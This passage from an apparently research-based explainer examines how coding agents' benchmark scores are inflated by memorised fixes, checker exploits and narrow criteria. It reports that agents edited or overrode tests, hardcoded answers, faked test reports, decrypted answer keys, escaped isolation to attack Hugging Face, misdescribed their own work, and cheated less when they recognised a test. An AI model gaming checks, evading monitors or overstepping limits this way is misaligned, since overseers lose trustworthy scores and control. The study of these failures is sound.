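The reasons for rejection belong to different failures. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they are false positives if the criterion is a working repair. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, like the tangled date function. The criterion is at fault in those cases, because the test suite didn't check for tidy code.

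This doesn't show that training on test results made the patches worse. A gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance that widened as models improved would be evidence of this, and METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster. But when METR compared only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

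METR's reviewers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a flawed test rejects valid work only when the agent has produced some. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true share with valid work among the failed patches could also be as high as 19%.

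### Fixes from a project's own future

An agent can look up a fix it doesn't remember. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied the fixes for about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's recorded history. That history included changes made after the task's intended starting point.

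Even with the later history removed, agents can look for the fix elsewhere. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, reports that after the company cleaned up the local copy of a project, its agents looked for the original project and its fix on GitHub, where many such projects keep their code. Blocking the site was harder than the company had expected.

A copied fix is correct, so the tests should accept it. The failure is contamination during the test, which CAISI calls solution contamination, and the agent does the optimising by searching for an easier route. Fresh tasks would expose this only if the agent can't reach the fixes. If the new tasks include their own later history, the agent can copy those fixes too, and its score won't fall. By contrast, a model that relies on memory should do worse on any repair published after its training.

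### Full marks for no work

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also tested how high a score could rise without any memory, copying or useful work. They built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, find its flaws and write an exploit. The exploit had to work in an official run, using only information and actions available to a model being tested.

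BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten agent benchmarks it examined. On nine, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified altered the test report, as the agent did in the second repair of the date function. BenchJack listed 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. In the most damaging flaws, either the agent and the checker shared an environment or the checker relied on output that the agent could alter.

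Patching the benchmarks stopped nearly all the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits in the patched versions, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on those four. Wang and colleagues conclude that the others need a new design, because no patch can separate an agent from a checker that runs in the same place.

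This is pure verifier hacking, with an auditing program doing the optimising. It shows that the scores could be faked, but not that companies faked the ones they published. The paper also misreports OpenAI's audit. It cites the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the tests, but the audit found tests that reject correct solutions.

Attackers succeed less often when they know less about the checker. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models looked for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without access to the checkers' code. They passed the checker without solving the task on 409 of them, or 22%. These models were also told to cheat, so the result measures how vulnerable the tasks are. NIST expects the threat to grow if more capable models become better at finding new ways to cheat.

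### A search for the answer key

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. When Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model solved two questions in a way nobody had intended. After hundreds of failed searches, it suspected that each question came from a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. It checked one answer with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

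The checker was correct to accept the answers, because they were right. The stated criterion required only a matching answer, not the search ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. This is also contamination, because the answers were available during the test, and the model caused it through its own actions. The trick would not have worked on new questions with unpublished answers. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour a safety failure, because it had not restricted how the model searched.

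Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records 11 unintended solutions of various kinds in the version of the test that used several agents together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Why random rewards seemed to work

Contamination can also mislead researchers about a reward. In 2025 researchers reported that a model could improve at mathematics even when training rewarded its answers at random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by giving each answer a 50% chance of earning reward, whether or not it was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, rose noticeably, while a Llama model gained little or got worse.

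The models then received only the first 60% of each problem. The Qwen model reproduced the remaining wording exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which were newer than the model. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it completed 20% of the problems from 2024 and none from 2025, though each year's sample is only 30 problems.

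When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had improved its MATH-500 score by helping it retrieve memorised answers. The model had also scored poorly on MATH-500 at first because the prompts used a chat format it had not been trained on. Training removed that handicap, which accounts for some of the apparent gain.

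The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence than the unfinished problems, because arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than novelty. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews another explanation, along with objections to it. The training method limits how much a word's probability can rise in one step, often to 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, but a word at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Even random rewards might therefore favour what the model was already likely to write. This explanation is compatible with contamination. The limit could explain why training strengthens the model's existing habits, and contamination could explain why those habits produce right answers on MATH-500.

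A model can't hack a random reward, because there is no criterion to satisfy and no checker to exploit. The benchmark failed because the model had memorized the answers during its initial training on web text, and later training made it more likely to produce them.

The same problem may affect research on verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of training questions. With clean rewards, it reached 75.85%. But Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete 21.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems word for word, so some of its apparent tolerance of reward errors may have been recall of the benchmark.

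### Software that gave the model the answers

Cheating by an agent can come from the software around the model, which writes its prompts and runs its tools. Companies that enter the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard submit a model together with this software. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 364 logs from the first-place entry, ForgeCode, which scored 81.8%. They used Meerkat, a program that groups similar logs and directs an agent to look for violations across them.

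ForgeCode's software gave the model a file of notes, which on two tasks clearly contained the exact answer the checker expected. Stein and colleagues took every result whose log mentioned the file and replaced it with the result from the next-best entry that used the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, and the entry dropped to 14th place. The drop may overstate the effect of the notes, since some of the replaced results could have been legitimate.

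Stein and colleagues call this developer cheating. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes something less clear-cut, in which the agent itself downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the file. Under the benchmark's rules, reward hacking by a model earns zero for that attempt, while cheating by an entrant leads to removal. The organisers listed ForgeCode under cheating but gave it zeros for the affected attempts. They did remove an entry from the company OpenBlock, which later apologised, because its software contained encrypted solutions.

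In the log that Stein and colleagues print, the model had notes recording that an earlier run earned no reward because its answer was wrong, followed by the right answer. If the software was passing on feedback from graded attempts, this is benchmark overfitting, the kind that comes from using a test repeatedly, except that the lesson was stored in a file instead of the model's weights. The checker was right to accept the answers it accepted, because they were correct. The developers or their software did the optimising, and another model given the same notes would have gained from them too.

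### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

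Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so honest work couldn't earn credit, as with the overly narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents on ExploitGym prove that they have broken into a program by submitting a secret string, and within hours the group could work out the right strings without breaking in. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the strings would have passed.

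Submitting those strings would have been verifier hacking if the criterion required a real break-in. The attack on Hugging Face was part of a search for a more general way to fool the scorer. The agents did the optimising together during the test, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. There is no evidence that memorised answers played a part.

METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. It also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the finding about motive doesn't show whether OpenAI's training had rewarded similar attempts to fool a scorer.

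## How can an investigator tell which failure inflated a score?

A coding agent's benchmark score may include repairs the agent remembered, repairs that passed by exploiting flaws in the checker, and repairs that work but that nobody would want to keep. All three get the same mark, so the score can't distinguish them. An investigator has to score the agent's work in other ways and compare the results.

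### Splitting the excess into three gaps

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a benchmark of repairs like the one to the date function. The company writes new repair tasks of the same kind, with equally good test suites, and the agent scores 70%. Programmers then regrade the new repairs by hand and find that 55% meet the stated criterion, which is that each function gives the right answer for every valid input. The people who will maintain the code judge 40% of the repairs useful.

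| Measurement | Share of tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks, original checker | 80% | |
| Fresh tasks, original checker | 70% | 10 points |
| Fresh tasks, careful regrading | 55% | 15 points |
| Fresh tasks, judged useful | 40% | 15 points |

As before, $v$ is the checker's verdict, $c$ the correct verdict under the stated criterion, and $g$ success at the intended goal. A bar marks an average over the old benchmark tasks or the new ones. The excess of the score over the true value is then

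$$\bar v_{\text{old}}-\bar g_{\text{new}}=(\bar v_{\text{old}}-\bar v_{\text{new}})+(\bar v_{\text{new}}-\bar c_{\text{new}})+(\bar c_{\text{new}}-\bar g_{\text{new}}).$$

The three differences on the right are the *reuse gap*, the *checker gap* and the *criterion gap*. In this example they are 10, 15 and 15 points, which add up to the full excess of 40. The equation holds for any four numbers because the middle terms cancel, so it can't be used to predict anything about AI systems. It does help match evidence to diagnoses, because benchmark overfitting should appear in the reuse gap, verifier hacking in the checker gap and reward hacking in the criterion gap. NIST makes two of the same distinctions when it asks that scoring functions "capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming or subversion".

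### Why the gaps need careful reading

The fresh tasks may be harder than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet images. If an agent that had never seen either set would score 4 points lower on the fresh repairs, overfitting accounts for only 6 of the 10 points. An investigator can roughly check this by running an older model, trained before the benchmark existed, on both sets. The drop could also easily be luck if the sets are small. A drop from 80% to 70% has a standard error of about 6 points with 100 tasks in each set, and about 2.7 points with 500.

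The checker gap is the share of responses that the checker wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects, so it can be negative. For example, the score is too low on the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests reject correct work. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so an investigator should count them separately. A gap of 15 points could mean 15% wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections, or 25% wrong acceptances and 10% wrong rejections.

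The failures also interact, so the size of each gap depends on the order in which the investigator measures them. Suppose the programmers also regrade the agent's old benchmark work and find that 60% of it meets the criterion. The checker gap on the old tasks is then 20 points instead of 15. Moving to fresh tasks under careful grading lowers the score by only 5 more, so reuse accounts for 5 points instead of 10. The total excess is still 40. The 5 points that moved from reuse to the checker come from exploits that work only on the old tasks, such as a wrong answer that the checker accepts on a single problem. These exploits involve both a faulty checker and a familiar test, so neither way of counting is more correct.

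The line between the checker gap and the criterion gap depends on how complete the written criterion is. Suppose that 10 of the 15 points in the checker gap come from functions that store the answers to the visible tests. If the criterion were only "all tests pass", those functions would pass careful regrading. The checker gap would shrink to 5 points and the criterion gap would grow to 25, leaving their sum at 30. An investigator who settles the criterion after seeing the results can therefore shift points from one gap to the other.

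Real audits run into these problems. Kouremetis found that removing cheated passes lowered scores on security tasks by about 15 points. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the secret answer from a file in the evaluation system, so the answers they submitted were right. Those passes belong in the criterion gap if the criterion was only to submit the right answer, but in the checker gap if it required a real break-in. Testing the models on fresh tasks first would have put part of the drop in the reuse gap, because they couldn't have found published solutions to those tasks.

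Fresh tasks measure the reuse gap most directly, though Bertran and colleagues' compression test can detect gross memorisation without fresh tasks. Measuring the criterion gap requires judging the work against the goal, as the rubric-free judges did with medical answers. Most recent work on detection concerns the checker gap.

### Hidden tests, edited files and judging models

A simple way to look for a checker gap is to run the agent's program on hidden tests, which the agent has not seen. These run the same program on new inputs, unlike a fresh task, which gives the agent a new problem. Hidden tests therefore expose the date function with a dozen stored answers, but they can't reveal benchmark overfitting, because a memorised repair passes them too.

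*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with two other detectors. The researchers gave each agent 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each problem came in a folder with a template, some tests and the script that ran them, and the agent could read and change every file. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

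The hidden-test detector flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. A second detector flagged any change to the test files. The third used language models to classify each solution, based on the problem and the final code, as a hack, a heuristic (a partial method that suits many of the tests) or a legitimate attempt. People then reviewed the flagged solutions.

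On the 145 problems with clear statements and sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 stored test answers in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. Claude Code used heuristics more often, in 20.7% of its solutions. One solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for every large input, because 0 was usually right.

Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristics, because they came from the same collection as the visible tests and the collection covered too narrow a range of inputs. In other runs, Claude Code stored the answers to only a few tests and failed other visible tests, so a detector that examines only passing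 solutions would have skipped those runs.

The file detector found six cases, all from Gemini CLI, and none of them raised a score. In five, the agent deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the testing script, but its solution also passed with the original script.

The judging models did best. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known hack and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues therefore concluded that hidden tests added little to a good judge, though they recommend the tests as a first filter that takes little compute. The evidence for the judges is thin, however, because the comparison included only about four confirmed hacks on clear problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four one time in sixteen. People also reviewed mainly what some detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed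 would probably not have been counted.

The remaining nine problems were ambiguous, and all three agents cheated on them far more often. In one, the agent must find a pair of numbers with a certain property. For one of the inputs, any pair $(A, 1)$ is a valid answer, but the checker accepts only $(20250126, 1)$. An honest program almost certainly fails this check. An agent that copies the expected pair into its code passes, and its answer is also correct by the problem statement. Codex stored answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

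GPT-5 made four mistakes as a judge of the Codex and Claude Code solutions to these nine problems. Two were missed hacks, in which the code matched an incorrect test. The judge had not seen the tests, so it mistook the bad code for an honest error. Gabor and colleagues say it is debatable whether an agent should follow the problem statement or the tests when they conflict. A better detector won't help until that is decided, because there is no agreed rule for the agent to have broken.

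### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible in *ImpossibleBench*, so they did not need to judge each solution. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to make the tests in existing coding tasks contradict the written description. A *one-off* change alters one expected result, so a test for a prime-number function might require it to report that 7 is not prime. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

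The standard prompt told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions. Every agent would score zero if the criterion were applied correctly, so an agent's entire score is its checker gap.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench Verified and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory tests. An older Claude model wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and returned a different answer the second time.

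These rates measure how readily an agent cheats under particular conditions. They don't measure how much cheating inflates an ordinary score, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution. The rates can also change greatly with the conditions. On conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, although both prompts forbade changes to the tests. When agents working on conflicting SWE-bench tasks could flag a problem for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks.

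The effect of difficulty also differs between benchmarks. Thaman found more exploits on harder versions of tasks that agents could solve honestly. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code to cheat successfully.

ImpossibleBench also misses some cheating. An agent that tries to cheat but still fails the tests gets the same score as an honest one, and Gabor and colleagues saw this happen. The benchmark counts correcting a wrong test as cheating, though they argue that doing so would often be helpful if the instructions didn't forbid it.

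When every pass is known to be a cheat, the logs of those passes can be used to test monitors, the language models that read an agent's log and look for misconduct. Zhong and colleagues gave monitors 193 such logs from contest problems and 2,371 from SWE-bench tasks. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to make a program stop using an outdated database setting. The agent instead gave that setting priority because the altered test required it, and explained this as "backward compatibility".

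Gabor and colleagues' judges may have looked nearly perfect because contest solutions are short and fit in one file. On larger projects, an audit can seriously understate the checker gap. If the true gap is 15 points and the monitor catches half of the false passes, the audit will show a gap of only 7.5 points. Dividing by the detection rate recovers the true gap, provided the monitor raises no false alarms and catches these cheats at the same rate as the cheats used to test it.

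Realistic test cases for that purpose have been scarce. METR (2025) noted a lack of public, labelled examples of misconduct by agents and released a collection called MALT to help supply them. The full collection has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR published 7,179 of the transcripts and withheld the rest to avoid contamination.

### When a program passes its tests in pieces

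The largest differences between visible and hidden tests come from long programming tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. An average of 93 hidden tests per task check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

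The researchers define the *reward hacking gap* as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. The hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, and a reference program passes both sets.

The clearest exploit came from a task to write a compiler for the C programming language. Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose by the visible score, so it kept the lookup table even though the real compiler did better on the hidden tests, which were the better measure.

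But the real compiler also had a gap, of 10 points, without any gaming. An agent that isn't gaming the tests can still pass simple ones and fail complicated ones because its program is unfinished. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as evidence that the agent has gamed the visible tests, yet when they inspected the agents' work, deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately, without the shared structure the features needed to work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and they write that this was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

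The researchers also added visible tests that combined features. This should have narrowed the gap if agents had fallen short only because the visible tests didn't reward a working whole. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. In those cases, the agents may have been unable to build the full program. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, as we would expect under either explanation.

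The gap tends to be larger on bigger projects. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 90th percentile of the gap rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. That figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, and size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The trend still matters when code is too long to read and people rely on a test report instead.

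$\Delta$ estimates part of the checker gap if the stated criterion is the written specification, but it belongs in the criterion gap if the criterion is only to pass the visible tests. Either way, it can't be used to detect memorised tasks or to assess qualities the specification leaves out, such as readability. As the paper acknowledges, a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the hidden tests are also finite. A program can also have no gap because it fails both sets of tests equally.

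When a task allows this kind of renaming, as Helff and colleagues' train puzzles do, the comparison is cleaner because the original and renamed versions are equally hard. No one has found a similar transformation for an operating system.

### What logs and confessions can establish

Investigators also read logs of what agents did, or ask the agents about it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried both on its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a secret string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

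A language-model monitor checked the logs for cheating attempts. According to Constantin, each model had 475 runs, and the share with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI calls its results lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. The results are also rates of attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating raised any score. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

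AISI misconfigured one task and accidentally made it impossible, as ImpossibleBench does deliberately. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Asking the models about their conduct did not work well. They didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In other cases, they considered there whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

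AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught, but this can't rule out cheating that reviewers failed to recognise. AISI says that manual review combined with its monitor can often detect cheating today, but that both may become less effective as models grow more capable. Review also takes time, which is a problem when evaluators are under pressure to report quickly. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

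### Models that recognise a test

All four numbers in the worked example come from tests. If an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, none of the three gaps includes the difference between its tested work and its ordinary work, even if the test responses are regraded perfectly.

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that this can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt a model into a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

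| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by 27 points and Fable 5.1's by only 4. An investigator who used the labelled version would have concluded that the newer model rarely cheats in this environment.

peralice describes the work as "very tentative", the product of a couple of days. The tests were expensive, so the post reports only one change to the prompt, which peralice chose because it had been the most telling in an earlier study. The prompt was also unlike anything the model would normally see. peralice later softened the post's title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid". A line about measuring behaviour may also work as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model had already guessed that it was in a test. The result is good evidence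 that the wording changed this model's conduct in one environment. It doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 recognises an unlabelled test, or how much it cheats in ordinary use.

Other observations in the post are a reason not to rely on honeypots alone. In a benchmark that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated at an average rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its rate was near zero in almost every environment. But on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws, which nobody had designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 did much of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. It also tuned the program to the test cases. peralice tentatively thinks the two models exploit weak graders about equally, which fits their equal rates in Gray Swan's tracker.

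peralice nearly dismissed the remaining honeypot cases as false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its own solutions looked honest. In fact, the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. A reviewer who had read only the model's summary would have sided with the model against the grader.

In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model might cheat less because it recognises a test, or it might refuse something it would otherwise have done. cheema separates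 *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same way regardless. A model could recognise every test and still give trustworthy results if its behaviour were invariant.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, then decrypted the answers to some of the questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) treats this as a threat to the integrity of evaluations. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model which recognises a test will look more honest, or less capable, than it is.

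One response is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) set coding tasks in the codebases that Google's alignment researchers use. Gemini models seldom seemed aware that they were being tested. When they did, the cause was usually a prompt that encouraged them to act more independently, not the environment. The researchers were looking for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, and found none without such prompting. Similar settings could help measure the checker gap, but regrading would be harder because work in a live codebase seldom has a known right answer.

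## Why does the remedy for one failure leave the others in place?

Suppose the company in the last example perfects its checker. On fresh repairs, the agent's score drops from 70% to 55%, which is the share that meet the stated criterion, so the checker gap is gone. But maintainers still find only 40% of the repairs useful, and the agent still remembers some of the fixes in the old benchmark. If the company then trains the agent against the new checker, perhaps 75% of its repairs will meet the criterion and only 45% will be useful. The criterion gap would have doubled from 15 points to 30, because the agent would have learned to exploit the criterion instead of faults in the checker.

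### Which remedy acts on which cause

The first remedy for a flawed objective is a better criterion. For the date function, the company could require readable code as well as passing tests. It could also deduct points for things the old rule didn't cover, such as pasting the same table in four places. Human reviewers can also catch faults that nobody thought to write down. But reviewing is slow, and if the reviewers' verdicts become the training reward, the agent may learn to please them instead of writing good code.

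A developer can also keep the flawed objective and limit how hard training optimises it. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward at distance $d$ from the starting model is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. It peaks at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

Stopping at $d^*$ avoids the decline but can't yield more than the peak gain. A better proxy that halves $\beta$ doubles both $d^*$ and the peak gain. The developer also needs a second, more trustworthy measure to find the peak, because the proxy's score keeps rising past it.

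The most basic remedy for a faulty checker is to isolate it. The developer puts the tests, expected answers, settings and scoring program where the agent can't read or change them, and runs the checks after the agent has finished. Such measures prevented most exploits in Thaman's benchmark. Isolation restricts access to the checker but doesn't make its scoring more accurate, which requires tests that cover more cases, or a stronger judge like the one that reduced undeserved credit in rubric training. In an adversarial audit, people or programs try to win undeserved credit so that the developer can fix the faults before the agent learns to exploit them in training.

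The remedy for benchmark overfitting is to test on tasks that have not already influenced the model or its developers. Keeping those tasks private delays the next leak, and limiting feedback, as the Ladder does, reduces how much each submission reveals about them. Kouremetis cites CTFusion, a hacking benchmark whose paper argues that only live, unreleased challenges offer a lasting fix, because people publish solutions to old ones.

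The table shows the main effect of each remedy when a developer uses it alone.

| Remedy | Reward hacking | Verifier hacking | Benchmark overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better criterion | Helps | Can harm if the rule is harder to check | Does nothing |
| Human review of the work | Helps | Helps | Does nothing |
| Limit on optimisation | Helps | Can help or harm | Does nothing about memorised answers |
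| Isolated checker | Does nothing | Helps against tampering | Helps if answers leak during the test |
| Stronger tests or judge | Can harm | Helps | Does nothing |
| Adversarial audit of the checker | Does nothing | Helps | Does nothing |
| Fresh or private tasks | Does nothing | Helps only if the exploit depends on the old tasks | Helps |
| Limited feedback | Does nothing | Can slow the search for exploits | Helps |

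Limits on optimisation have mixed effects. A penalty for moving away from the base model can slow the spread of an exploit, but it can also preserve mistakes that training would otherwise have removed.

### How a good remedy can miss

Fresh tasks don't stop an exploit that doesn't depend on the particular task. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 40% of repairs and, by doctoring the test report, gets the other 60% past the checker nine times in ten. It scores 94% on the old benchmark, and the same on fresh tasks and private tasks, because the same checker reads the same kind of report. The company might see no drop and conclude that the score was sound.

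A perfect checker can make a bad criterion more damaging. Suppose the company requires the repaired date function to agree with the old one on every pair of dates in its archive, forgetting that some of the old function's answers are wrong because of the leap-day bug. A checker that samples only a few pairs of autumn dates would accept a correct repair, but one that tests every pair would reject it, and training against that second checker would teach the agent to preserve the bug. In less extreme cases, a better checker is usually still worth having, as it was in Mahmoud's rubric training, though it didn't fix the rubric.

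Improving the criterion doesn't help with memorised tasks, and can increase the overfitting. The maintainers' published date repair is readable, so an agent that recalls it will satisfy a readability rule as well as the tests, but repairs the agent works out itself may not be readable. If the agent passes 80% of old tasks and 70% of fresh ones, requiring readability might reduce those figures to 75% and 45%. The old benchmark would then overstate the agent's performance on fresh tasks by 30 points instead of 10.

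Hidden tests catch the date function that stores a dozen answers, and hidden tasks catch the agent that remembers published repairs. Neither catches a falsified test report if the agent can alter the software that runs the tests. SWE-bench Verified already hides its tests from the agent, but BenchJack's exploit still earned a nearly perfect score on it.

A developer can overfit a checker to the cases used to repair it. Suppose a developer collects 100 known exploits and tries 20 versions of a judging model, each of which would catch 80% of all such exploits. If their results are independent, the best version will score about 87% on the collection by luck. The developer will then expect 13% of exploits to get through, when the true figure is 20%. Editing the judge after each miss could make the error larger, since the edits may fit only those examples. Huang's fine-tuned judge improved on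 a fixed set of answers but then accepted a single bracket during training, so a better score on such a set guarantees little. A second collection gives a better estimate as long as nobody uses it to repair the judge or choose between versions.

Some remedies also interfere with each other. Private tasks are harder to memorise, but faults in their tests are harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by comparing the tests with the task descriptions, which outsiders can't do with a private benchmark unless its owner gives them access. Hiding the tests from the agent can also lead to fewer honest solutions, as *ImpossibleBench* showed.

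### Training against a known exploit

Sometimes a developer can recognise an exploit but can't be sure of removing every opportunity for it. Researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to compare several ways to stop training from reinforcing an exploit in this situation.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode website and told it that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. They didn't mention that a function with that name in the model's answer would replace the real one. The model could therefore submit a wrong solution along with its own `run_tests()` that checked nothing. This is verifier hacking, since the solution fails the problem's real tests.

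Before training, the model used or attempted this exploit in 0.09% of responses. In every unprotected training run, the model discovered it within about 80–100 steps. After 200 steps, the models used it to make wrong solutions pass on 79% of the evaluation problems. On another 14%, they wrote a correct solution and replaced the function anyway. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the models had learned something more general than overwriting a function called `run_tests()`.

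Preventing the hack during training worked very well. Models trained on the same problems, but unable to replace the function, never received reward for hacking, and they hacked in about 0% of cases even when the evaluation gave them the chance.

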